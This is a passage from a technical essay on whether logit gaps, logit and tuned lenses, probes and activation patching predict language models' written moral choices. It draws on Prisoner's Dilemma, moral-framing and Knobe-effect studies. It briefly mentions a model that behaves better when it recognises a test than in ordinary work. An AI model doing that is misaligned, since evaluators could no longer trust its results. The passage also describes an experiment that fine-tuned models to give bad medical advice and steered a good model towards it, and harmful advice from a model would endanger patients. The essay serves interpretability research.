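Refusals explain a large part of the mismatch but not all of it. The smallest Llama 2 model refused as many as 51.4 per cent of the survey questions. In a separate test of general knowledge, it refused every question in the "moral scenarios" category. A researcher who read only the option scores would have recorded a moral judgement for each of those questions, even though the model had refused to answer.

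Telling models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between first-token scores and written answers for most of them, but showing them a sample answer often increased it. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85 per cent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32.1 per cent under a strict instruction without a sample. The model's written answers were spread more evenly, and copying the sample affected them far less than it affected the first-token scores.

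These models are old, and a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found one model, Mistral, whose first token matched its text and was about as robust to prompt changes as the text was. Shen and colleagues later put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to several model families, and neither token scores nor generated text held up consistently better when they reworded the prompt.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) still found a gap between scores and text in responses to moral scenarios. The scenarios describe a government that restricts a right, for instance by detaining people without charge. Models responded both with a number from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) and with a paragraph that GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale. For the numbers, the researchers used the log-probabilities of the five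 digits where a provider exposed them, and ten sampled answers where it did not.

On 20 scenarios that four people had also rated, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.24 points above the human average in the digit format and 0.85 above it in free text. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.14 above the average in the digit format and 0.60 below it in free text. The human ratings were the same in both comparisons, so changing the format moved Maverick about 0.6 points towards endorsement and Claude about 0.7 points towards rejection.

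Samway and colleagues stress that none of eleven models differed significantly from the humans in the digit format, while nine did in free text. This is weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because the average difference was 0.22 points in one format and 0.29 in the other, and some of the non-significant differences were larger than some of the significant ones. The shifts within individual models are stronger evidence, although 20 scenarios is a small sample.

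Some of the disagreement may also come from how behaviour was measured. Two people rated 100 of the free-text answers on the five-point scale and chose the same number for only 56 per cent of them. GPT-4.1 matched one of them on 80 per cent of the answers and the other on 62 per cent. If the judge was unreliable, even a metric that tracked the text perfectly would sometimes appear wrong.

### Reasoning before the answer

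Many current models write out a line of reasoning before they act. Let $r$ be one possible piece of reasoning and $\Delta(x, r)$ the gap at the position where the action begins, after the model has written $r$. If only two actions are possible, the overall rate of cooperation is an average over everything the model might have reasoned:

$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta(x,r)/T}}$$

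For each line of reasoning, the gap at the end still gives the exact odds. The formula doesn't include the gap before the reasoning starts. Suppose that initial gap is +0.9, which suggests a cooperation rate of 71 per cent. If 70 per cent of the model's lines of reasoning end with a gap of −3 and the rest with +3, the model will cooperate 32 per cent of the time.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed the last-layer reading through the reasoning of a model playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had no moral fine-tuning. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents, and saw the payoffs and up to ten previous rounds before each move. The prompt gave a 70 per cent chance that the game would continue after the current round.

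The researchers split the reasoning for each round into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the text off, closed the reasoning section and added a question about which action the model would take. They then converted the last-layer logits for Cooperate and Defect into a two-way probability. They used the same method with a second question, about which kind of opponent the model was facing.

They report the average probability of the best action before and after the reasoning. The best action is to defect against the first three opponents below and cooperate with tit-for-tat, so these averages can be converted into probabilities of cooperation.

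| Opponent | Probability of cooperating, before reasoning | Probability of cooperating, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Always defects | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Plays at random | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Before the reasoning, the last layer leaned towards cooperation by about the same amount against all four opponents. Afterwards, it leaned towards defection against all four. Anyone who took the early reading as the model's disposition would have described the model as cooperative, even with the right code and the right layer.

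The fifth opponent cooperates until the model defects once, then defects from then on, so the best action depends on the stage of the game. Against this opponent, reasoning raised the probability of the best action from 0.41 to 0.88. Reasoning lowered this probability only against tit-for-tat. The model often mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and in 94.6 per cent of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in its reasoning.

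The reading for the action settled at a median of 98 per cent of the way through the text. The reading for the opponent settled much earlier when the opponent was easy to recognise, at 29 per cent for the one that always defects and 40 per cent for the one that always cooperates. A last-layer reading for the action therefore becomes reliable at about the point where waiting for the action itself would take almost no extra time.

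Even the reading at the end comes from an added question, whereas in the game the model had to finish with a line that began "FINAL ACTION". A different question can get a different answer. The reading before any reasoning is even more artificial, because it forces a model built to reason at length to answer without reasoning. The study covers one medium-sized model and opponents that never adapt, so the size of the shift may not carry over to other models or opponents.

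### A different prompt for the metric

Researchers often compute a metric on a short multiple-choice version of a task and measure behaviour on a longer, more natural one. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, show how sensitive multiple-choice results can be to how the options are presented. They used ten open models to simulate people's answers to political surveys, with eight methods of getting a fixed-choice answer. They presented the options in four versions, either in full or as letters, and in the original or reversed order. They then measured how well each method's answers agreed across the four versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

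For the largest models, reading the first token's probabilities scored 0.27. Forcing the reply to start with "My answer is" before reading the token raised that only to 0.32. Letting the model answer freely and then classifying its answer scored 0.76. The study compares models with human respondents and does not test one method against another within the same model. But if reordering the options changes the token reading and not the free answer, the two cannot agree in both orders.

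The link weakens further when the tasks differ more. Shen and colleagues tested whether the values they read from a model predicted how it would rate actions in everyday situations. For example, a model that gives family great importance should approve of someone who takes in elderly parents. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so the values usually accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the ratings. These ratings are only stated preferences, and a model's actions as an agent may match the values even less.

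Some findings still hold when the test changes from multiple choice to free text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares ways of changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The method that worked best on multiple-choice questions was also best on most datasets when GPT-4 rated open-ended answers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering on open-ended answers for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination and found that the effects carried over unevenly. Neither result could be predicted from the architecture, so both add to what we know about the models.

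### Decoding settings

A researcher who computes a probability at temperature 1 and then tests the model at 0.7, or with greedy decoding, should expect a mismatch.

| Decoding rule | Cooperation rate, gap +2.2 | Cooperation rate, gap +0.1 | Cooperation rate, gap −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Greedy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

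Greedy decoding depends only on the sign of the gap. Fine-tuning that moved the gap from −0.1 to +0.1 would turn a model that always defects into one that always cooperates, although little inside it had changed. Fine-tuning that moved the gap from +0.1 to +2.2 would not change the greedy counts.

Llama-3-8B favoured defection on every prompt that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave it, so with greedy decoding it would never cooperate on them. But its last-layer probabilities imply that if it sampled at temperature 1 from only the two actions, it would cooperate in about 39 per cent of answers.

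Low temperatures also make rare actions harder to detect. Shen and colleagues calculate that five samples at temperature 0.7 have an 81 per cent chance of missing an option that has a 10 per cent probability at temperature 1. In a two-way choice, the lower temperature cuts that probability to about 4 per cent, so the chance that all five samples miss the option is $0.96^5$, or roughly 0.81. In moral fine-tuning, the rare action may be the one a laboratory most wants to find.

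*MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning built on fables, takes the decoding rule into account when it compares two ways of scoring answers: the token the model generates and the option with the highest log-probability. At temperature 0 the two are identical, so the comparison uses temperature 1 and three runs of 100 items. Running it at temperature 0 would have produced perfect agreement and no information. (The identity also assumes that an option label is the likeliest token, which was often false for the chattier models that Wang and colleagues tested.)

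### Averages

Reports usually give one average gap for a set of prompts. Converting that average into a probability gives the wrong cooperation rate, because the curve that links gaps to probabilities flattens at both ends. For example, two prompts with gaps of +6 and −4 have an average gap of +1, which converts to a cooperation rate of 0.73 at temperature 1. Their actual rates are 0.998 and 0.018, which average 0.51.

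An average can even have the wrong sign, because a large gap on one prompt can outweigh smaller gaps in the other direction on many others. For example, gaps of +10, −1, −1 and −1 average +1.75, which suggests a strong preference for cooperation. But greedy decoding would defect on three of the four prompts, and sampling at temperature 1 would cooperate about 45 per cent of the time.

The remedy is to convert the gap between the two answers' logits into a probability for each question and then average the probabilities, as Raj does.

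Repeated games need a further correction because the opponent's moves determine which prompts the model sees. Suppose the gap is +3 after the opponent has cooperated and −3 after it has defected. On a test set with equal numbers of both histories, the model's average probability of cooperating is 50 per cent. In play, it would cooperate 95 per cent of the time with an opponent that always cooperates and 5 per cent of the time with one that always defects, so the test-set average would be wrong for both opponents.

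### A safety margin and the advice people would read

An exploratory experiment that one researcher posted online in 2026 combines several of these problems. It concerns medical advice rather than moral choice, but it also uses fine-tuned models, a logit metric and a separate judgement of what the models wrote. The two models, based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each had an adapter trained to give bad medical advice. The metric was a margin on multiple-choice questions, the score of the safe answer minus the score of the unsafe one. Another language model judged behaviour by rating the written answers as safe, borderline or unsafe, without knowing which condition had produced them.

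The researcher first looked for the smallest set of parts that would repair the Qwen model. They divided the model into 1,008 parts (784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward layers) and used the adapter's weights to choose 200 to test. In each test, they copied one part's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same prompt. They then combined the parts that raised the margin most, adding one at a time and checking that the score on unrelated science questions stayed within a set limit. The final set was 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19.

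Copying these heads raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36. The original model gave 30. The margin had guided the search, so it clearly contained useful information about the written advice. It was much less useful for comparing one remedy with another:

| Qwen model | Margin | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | +25.6 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model with 17 heads copied in | +14.2 | 27 | 8 | 1 |
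| Bad model with a safety instruction | +12.7 | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Bad model with three safe examples in the prompt | +11.7 | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The safety instruction did slightly better than the three examples on the margin, but the examples produced more than twice as many safe written answers, a difference of about three standard errors. The large difference in advice despite nearly equal margins matters more than the reversal in order.

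Margins this large also leave little difference in behaviour to measure on the multiple-choice questions themselves. In a two-way choice, a margin of 12 already gives the safe answer a probability of 0.99999, so raising the margin to 25 has almost no effect on which answer the model picks.

In the second part of the experiment, the researcher tried to make the good model, the original Qwen, behave badly. The researcher subtracted its average activations from the fine-tuned model's to get a direction, then added that direction to the original model's activations at layer 15, scaled to half their typical size. The control was a random direction of the same size.

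| Original model | Margin | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +25.1 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Random direction added | +19.9 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad-advice direction added | −0.2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The margin fell by 25.3 with the real direction and by 5.2 with the random one, but the written answers did not clearly differ. With the real direction, 9 of the 15 answers were still safe, compared with 12 with the random one, and only one more was unsafe. The difference in safe answers could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.43). From the margin alone, the researcher could have concluded that a single direction installs the bad behaviour, which the written answers do not establish.

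Removing the direction from the bad model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15, a larger effect than adding it to the good model had. The researcher suspects that fine-tuning spread the behaviour over many existing parts of the model, which would make it easier to disrupt than to install, but this explanation is untested. Averaging could also contribute to the mismatch, since a margin near zero may combine strongly safe and strongly unsafe readings, and so could the difference in form between the multiple-choice and written questions.

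The samples are small, each condition used a single random seed, and no clinician checked the ratings. After the researcher loosened one limit in the search, the repair also worked on the Llama model, where safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30. The injection result is best read as showing that a margin can collapse while most of the advice stays safe, but how often this happens is unknown.

### Agreement that could have failed

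When the margin and the written answers agreed in this experiment, the agreement was evidence because they could have disagreed. The margin picked out 17 heads, and judging the text could have shown that copying them had no effect on the advice, just as it showed almost no effect for the injected direction. The match between a last-layer gap and the next token on the same prompt could not have failed in this way, so it is not informative.

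Even free-text answers can agree with the last layer by chance. Suppose a morally fine-tuned model cooperates in 95 per cent of its written answers and the last-layer gap favours cooperation on 95 per cent of the prompts. If the two were unrelated, they would still agree in $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or about 90 per cent, of cases, so 90 per cent agreement would be no better than chance.

The likelihood ratio makes the difference concrete. Suppose a gap that predicts free-text choices would agree with them on 95 per cent of prompts, and one that doesn't would agree on 60 per cent. If they agree on 18 prompts out of 20, the evidence favours the predictive gap by

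$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.60}\right)^{18}\left(\frac{0.05}{0.40}\right)^{2} \approx 61$$

If the model cooperates so often that both kinds of gap would agree on 95 per cent of prompts, the same 18 agreements give a ratio of 1.

The choice of model and prompts therefore matters as much as the number of comparisons. A gap that always favoured cooperation would match nearly every move by Tennant and colleagues' deontological agent. Their combined-reward agent split its moves about evenly between cooperation and defection, so a gap computed on the training prompt could easily fail to predict its choices in a reworded game. A good match there would be worth reporting.

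## Do readings from earlier layers show what drives the choice?

Only the logit gap at the last layer determines the model's choice between two tokens. Researchers who treat a gap computed at layer 12 as the model's leaning at that layer assume that the state already has the form the output matrix uses, that later layers will preserve the leaning, and that the choice depends on it. Final-layer agreement cannot test these assumptions, since readouts that differ at every earlier layer can all agree at the last one. Researchers can test some of them by changing an earlier activation and measuring what happens to the output.

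### Coordinates that change with depth

Suppose the residual stream has three entries, and the output matrix takes the score for Cooperate from the first entry and the score for Defect from the second. If an early layer records a decision to cooperate in the third entry and a late layer copies it into the first, the logit lens will show no preference until the late layer.

The lens can also show a preference that the model doesn't have. If the later layers add about 2 to the gap on every prompt, whatever the opponent has done, then a prompt that leaves the model undecided, with a final gap of 0, will have an earlier gap of about −2. That converts to a 12 per cent probability of cooperating. The lens would appear to show an early lean towards defection only because it leaves out the constant that the later layers add. Belrose and colleagues point out that the contributions the lens leaves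 out may be far from zero on average. They also found that the statistical structure of the activations drifts steadily with depth, and that a few entries with very high variance appear in only some layers.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for both problems by learning a map and a constant for each layer. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, it had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. Belrose and colleagues also found the directions in the activations that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model. Removing them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, which is evidence that the lens and the model rely on similar features.

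They also found that a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. A researcher could therefore train the lens once, on the original model, and use it unchanged before and after moral fine-tuning, so that retraining the lens could not cause any change in the readings. But Vicuna's training did not involve a moral rule, so the researcher would have to check that the lens still works on the morally fine-tuned model.

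Later work shows that readings from earlier layers depend heavily on the choice of lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers the tuned lens mostly ranks very common words first, while the logit lens mostly ranks rarer ones first. The paper concluded that this pattern reflected information in the early layers, after checking whether the tuned lens had simply learned in training to guess common words when it had little information. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a decoding accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 in the middle layers with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens. When the model turned "best" into "worst", the logit lens showed the process only from layer 9, six layers later than the tuned lens. The starting layer in a claim that moral fine-tuning "acts from layer 20" could shift by as much with a different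 lens.

Reading only two tokens is also a problem in a model's middle layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which uses the logit lens on models that label news articles A or B, notes that the top token in these layers is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. If the lens gives Cooperate a probability of 0.00002 and Defect 0.00001 at some layer, rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives cooperation a probability of 0.67. That looks like a moderate preference, even though almost all the probability is on other words. Reporting the original probabilities alongside the rescaled one would show this.

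### Information that the model does not use

Even an accurate reading may pick up information that does not affect the choice, because later layers can cancel what earlier ones wrote. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a token ranked highly at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

The same question applies to probes. A deontological agent that has learned to write "action1" on every prompt still receives the opponent's last move as text, and its activations probably carry that move through many layers. A probe could then tell cooperating opponents from defecting ones almost perfectly, even though the opponent's move has no effect on the agent's choice.

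One common safeguard is a control task, which gives each word a random label and tests whether the probe can learn those labels too. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that control tasks expose probes that score well by memorising words. They do not show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Before the Choice* (2026) summarises work by Ravichander and colleagues (2021) showing that probes can be highly accurate for properties that a model doesn't need for its task. To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar and colleagues (2021) used amnesic probing, which removes the direction a probe has found and measures how much the model's performance changes.

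Even at the last layer, a probe can recover information that the model did not act on. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials on which a model had given the wrong answer, in a task with about 50 possible answers. In one condition, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct answer 73.9 per cent of the time, about 37 times the rate expected from guessing. The logit lens at the same layer would have agreed with behaviour on every trial, because it would have given the model's own wrong answer.

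*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether the features that match a probe also drive behaviour in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe for whether statements are true. It split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few components from a large set. It then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing features that appeared in both changed up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. The study tested truthfulness rather than moral choice, but a probe for cooperation could also match features that have little effect on what the model chooses.

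Conversely, a low probe score is weak evidence that a layer doesn't matter. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found two separate directions in three instruction-tuned models. One tracked the style of moral reasoning and the other tracked whether the judgement was favourable, each with a correlation above 0.85. The paper's conclusion reports a large causal effect for the reasoning-style direction. A metric of moral choice would need the same causal evidence for the judgement direction.

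### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching tests use directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a researcher could apply it as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in whether the opponent cooperated or defected in the last round.
2. Run the model on the first prompt (the clean run) and save the activation at one layer and one position.
3. Run the model on the second prompt (the corrupt run) and record the final gap.
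4. Run the second prompt again, but replace its activation at that layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.
5. Compare the three gaps.

The usual summary is the fraction of the difference that the patch recovers:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}$$

If the clean gap is +3, the corrupt gap is −1 and the patched gap is +2, then $R$ is 3/4. $R$ is 0 when the patch has no effect and 1 when it fully restores the clean result. $R$ is unreliable when the clean and corrupt gaps are close. With gaps of 0.2 and 0.1, a patch that changed the gap by 0.3 would give an $R$ of 3, so researchers usually leave such pairs out.

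Patching also has a guaranteed result at the last layer. If the researcher copies the whole residual stream at the answer position after the final layer, $R$ is 1 for every model and every pair of prompts, because the output depends on nothing else. Before the first layer, $R$ is 0 if both prompts end in the same token. The useful information is where $R$ changes from 0 to 1 and which parts of the model are responsible.

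### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

In *Decoded but Unused*, a 2026 workshop paper, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz took 50 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones* and wrote three versions of each, one sympathetic to the person who acted, one condemning them, and one abstract. They asked models whether the actions were justified and measured the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. They mainly compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests in general, which is a broader change than moral fine-tuning.

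| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, sympathetic minus condemning | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Best probe accuracy for the framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Alignment cosine at layer 25 | +0.04 | +0.31 |

The probe could tell sympathetic from condemning versions in both models, with an accuracy of at least 0.85 at every layer. But only the instruction-tuned model's answers changed with the framing. The two models would have looked almost identical from the probe results alone.

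The alignment cosine measures whether the difference between framings points towards the answer. Let $\delta_{\text{frame}}(\ell)$ be the average activation for sympathetic versions at layer $\ell$ minus the average for condemning ones, and let $\delta_{\text{judge}}$ be the output matrix's column for "Yes" minus its column for "No". Then

$$\rho(\ell) = \frac{\delta_{\text{frame}}(\ell) \cdot \delta_{\text{judge}}}{\lVert \delta_{\text{frame}}(\ell) \rVert \, \lVert \delta_{\text{judge}} \rVert}$$

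Suppose $\delta_{\text{judge}}$ is the two-dimensional vector (1, −1). A framing difference of (1, 1) gives a cosine of 0. A probe could separate the framings perfectly, but the difference would raise the "Yes" and "No" scores equally. A framing difference of (3, 1) gives a cosine of 0.45 and raises the "Yes" score more. In the pretrained model, the cosine stayed within 0.05 of zero at all 34 layers. In the instruction-tuned model, it was below 0.05 up to layer 22 and then rose to its peak at layer 25. As a control, Konrad and colleagues replaced "Yes" and "No" with unrelated pairs such as "cat" and "dog", for which the cosine never rose much above 0.05.

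The cosine is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a peak cosine of 0.25, not far below Gemma's, but its answers shifted by only 3.60 logits. The cosine also uses the columns of the output matrix, so it relies on the same assumption as the logit lens, that the layer already shares the output's coordinates.

The patching results do not depend on that assumption. Konrad and colleagues patched the residual stream at the final token after excluding dilemmas where the two framings gave nearly the same answer. At layer 20, copying the condemning activation into the sympathetic run recovered 0.885 of the difference, and copying in the other direction recovered 0.521. They attribute the asymmetry to the model's default, which is to condemn unless the framing pushes it the other way. Its average gap was about −12 for condemning versions, −8 for abstract ones and +0.10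 for sympathetic ones. The 0.521 figure is fragile, though. Under a stricter exclusion rule, which reduced the sample from 83 dilemmas to 65, it fell to 0.234, while the 0.885 figure fell only to 0.787.

Konrad and colleagues also traced the effect to individual attention heads. They scored each head by how far its output differed between framings in the direction of $\delta_{\text{judge}}$, then replaced the output of each of the ten highest-scoring heads with its average over the whole dataset. The shift fell by 59 per cent, from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers, repeated ten times, changed the shift by an average of +0.23 (standard deviation 0.95). The chosen heads clearly matter far more than random ones. But they were chosen for their direct contribution to the gap, using the same 100 dilemmas as in the test, so the arithmetic alone would produce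 some reduction.

Their most informative result on earlier readings comes from removing whole directions at layer 20. Removing $\delta_{\text{judge}}$, the direction that the logit lens reads, reduced the shift by only 20 per cent. Removing four other directions, which capture the difference between framings and are perpendicular to $\delta_{\text{judge}}$, reduced it by 82 per cent. The best of 20 random sets of four directions reduced it by 23 per cent. So at layer 20, the logit lens could hardly detect most of what would later determine the answer. By layer 28, however, removing $\delta_{\text{judge}}$ reduced the shift by 81 per cent.

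All of these effects are changes in the final Yes–No gap, the paper's behavioural measure. Konrad and colleagues did not compare this gap with verdicts that the models wrote out, so their interventions link earlier activations to the last layer but leave the step from there to written judgements untested. The pretrained model, which has no training in answering questions, may also respond weakly to any question in this format. If so, its shift of +0.04 would not show that it leaves moral framing unused in general.

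The shift is robust within this format. It was positive in all ten instruction-tuned models tested, ranging from 3.60 to 17.75 logits. In the Gemma model, it remained positive when the names were removed from 40 of the dilemmas, but it fell from 8.96 to 6.19, so familiarity with the stories may account for part of it.

It is less clear whether instruction tuning generally strengthens the link between moral content and output. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measured the effects of attention heads on pairs of moral texts before and after instruction tuning. The total effect fell in five of seven models, by up to 48 per cent, and rose in two, but the way it was divided among the heads changed little. According to the paper, raw effects can be misleading without matched non-moral pairs, because a larger effect on moral texts may have nothing to do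 with their moral content.

### A late swing in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to read Llama-3-8B's choice layer by layer. The reading moved from defection to a 0.952 probability of cooperation at layer 30, then fell to 0.393 at layer 31, the last layer. The first version of their paper, *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, reported a peak of 0.84 from a different sample of prompts. It described the swing as a "prosocial override", in which the model computes that defecting is the best move and its late layers suppress that answer.

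The logit gap falls from about +3.0 at layer 30 to −0.4 at layer 31. The last layer would have agreed with the output just as well if layer 30 had shown a 5 per cent probability of cooperation instead of 95. We therefore can't tell from this agreement whether the model formed a cooperative intention and dropped it, or whether the lens gave a wrong reading of a state that the last layer had yet to convert.

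The early lean towards defection may have simpler causes than strategic reasoning. The prompt contains the words "Nash: both defect", and its last line names both actions. In some models, the logit lens often returns input tokens at early layers, so these words may have produced part of the reading. The Circle and Square version of the game showed that the action names also affect how the larger models play.

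Lekeas and Stamatopoulos first suggested that training on human feedback had probably caused the override. They later applied the lens to the pretrained version of the same model and found a stronger override. The probability of cooperation passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high through the final layer. They now conclude that instruction tuning restrains the cooperative tendency and did not create it. The comparison uses their earlier set of prompts, but it shows why a late cooperative peak in a morally fine-tuned model would not be evidence that the moral training caused it. A researcher would also need the same reading from the model before moral training.

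They also intervened on the activations in two ways. Steering added a multiple of a "cooperative" vector at three layers and at every position in the text. Clamping replaced the layer-22 state's component along the vector with a fixed amount, at the final position only. They repeated both with three vectors extracted from new prompts and with three random directions. Without intervention, the probability of cooperation was about 0.38.

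| Direction | Steering, −5 | Steering, +40 | Clamping, −30 | Clamping, +30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 0.005 | 0.953 | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Three re-extracted vectors | 0.018–0.041 | 0.996–0.998 | 0.020–0.048 | 0.081–0.506 |
| Three random directions | 0.128–0.739 | 0.001–0.157 | 0.039–0.858 | 0.038–0.111 |

The random directions also had large effects. Under the same clamp, one raised the probability of cooperation to 0.858 and another cut it to 0.039, so a large change is no evidence that a direction has anything to do with cooperation. The evidence for the original vector is that it consistently moved the reading up or down according to its sign. But it is hard to call it the model's cooperative direction, because the re-extracted vectors were almost identical to one another and almost perpendicular to the original (average cosine −0.014). They steered strongly but had much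 less effect under upward clamping.

The text the model wrote under these interventions limits the claim further. At the strongest steering towards cooperation, the reading was 0.953, but the model repeated a non-Latin token. With no intervention, it continued the prompt with "Please respond with your answer" and did not name an action. These prompts lacked the chat template that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used when the models played each other. In those games the 8B model, answering directly, cooperated in about 2 per cent of rounds, whereas a final reading of 0.393 would imply about 35 per cent at the same temperature. The game histories also differed, so the template may not fully explain the gap.

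One of the negative results came from a bug. The first version reported that removing the five attention heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the output by exactly 0.000 in every condition, and inferred that the override was spread across the model. In fact, the code had not removed any heads. The corrected experiment first removes a whole layer to confirm that the intervention can change the reading, then tests single heads.

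### Patching a fine-tuned model with its original

Patching can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) studied the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more readily when it is harmful than when it is helpful. In one scenario, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies but not caring. They gave models 40 scenarios with harmful side effects and 40 with helpful ones, and asked how intentional each side effect was on a scale from 0 to 10. The main measure is the rating the models generated, sampled 283 times per scenario, rather than a logit gap.

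The instruction-tuned versions of three models showed a much larger effect than the pretrained versions. Raimondi and colleagues then ran the pretrained model up to a given layer and passed its residual stream through the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model. They repeated this for every layer and reported the smallest difference in ratings. The table also gives percentage scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

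| Model | Difference in ratings: pretrained | Fine-tuned | Smallest after patching | MMLU: pretrained | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 63.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 59.5 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.7 |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that patching a single critical layer removes the bias, and that the bias is therefore located in a specific set of layers. The first claim matches what they observed, but "a single layer" understates how much the patch changes. The residual stream after layer 20 contains the contributions of layers 1 to 20, so replacing it removes the effects of fine-tuning on all of those layers. A patch after the last layer would leave only the fine-tuned model's final normalisation and output matrix, so a small difference in ratings there would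 be little evidence of where the bias came from.

The general knowledge scores suggest that the patch undid much of the fine-tuning. In all three models, the MMLU score moved at least three quarters of the way back to its pretrained level, rising for Mistral and falling for the other two. Raimondi and colleagues describe the losses on four benchmarks as minor, at around 1 per cent, but that figure averages gains and losses. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by almost 10 points.

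Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also makes the reduction look larger than it is. In two of the patched models, the difference in ratings fell well below that of their own pretrained versions, which is easier to explain if the smallest of several dozen values was small partly by chance. Choosing the layer on half of the scenarios and testing it on the other half would show how much of the reduction is real. To find out which layers fine-tuning changed in the relevant way, the researchers could replace only what one layer adds to the stream and keep the earlier layers' contributions.

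## What besides a moral disposition could produce the agreement?

Even if the logit gap predicts a model's written choices on new prompts, including many where the prediction could easily have been wrong, the gap and the choices may have a common cause that has nothing to do with morality. Whatever makes a model write "action1" also raises the score of the digit 1.

If a model is disposed to act on a moral rule, its choice should depend on the facts the rule mentions, such as whether the opponent has just cooperated, and not on the labels, the wording or the setting. Each rival explanation in the table predicts something different in at least one situation, so an experiment can tell them apart.

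| Rival explanation | Prediction | Test that separates it from a moral disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for an action label or position | The model stays with "action1", or with the first option, when its meaning changes | Swap the labels' meanings and, separately, their order |
| A rule confined to one game | The moral choices disappear outside the training format | Offer similar moral choices in unrelated settings |
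| General approval or yes-saying | The model favours "yes", or anything presented as right, whatever the moral theory | Reverse the question, and compare the metric with one built for a competing theory |
| Response to the prompt's vocabulary | The choice changes with the words although the payoffs stay the same | Reword the prompt with the payoffs fixed, then change the payoffs with the wording fixed |
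| A trace of the training text | The metric shifts by a similar amount on text that involves no choice | Compute the metric on unrelated text before and after fine-tuning |
| Recognition of the test as a test | The model chooses well in obvious tests and worse in ordinary work | Put the same choice inside a routine task |

Several of these causes can be present in the same model, and they can coexist with a moral disposition. The practical question is usually how much each one contributes to the agreement.

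### Cooperation after each possible round

An average cooperation rate leaves out most of the information these tests need. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the previous round has four possible outcomes, written CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's move first. A cooperation profile lists how often the agent cooperates after each outcome.

| Agent | CC | CD | DC | DD | Average | Defects against a cooperator |
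|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
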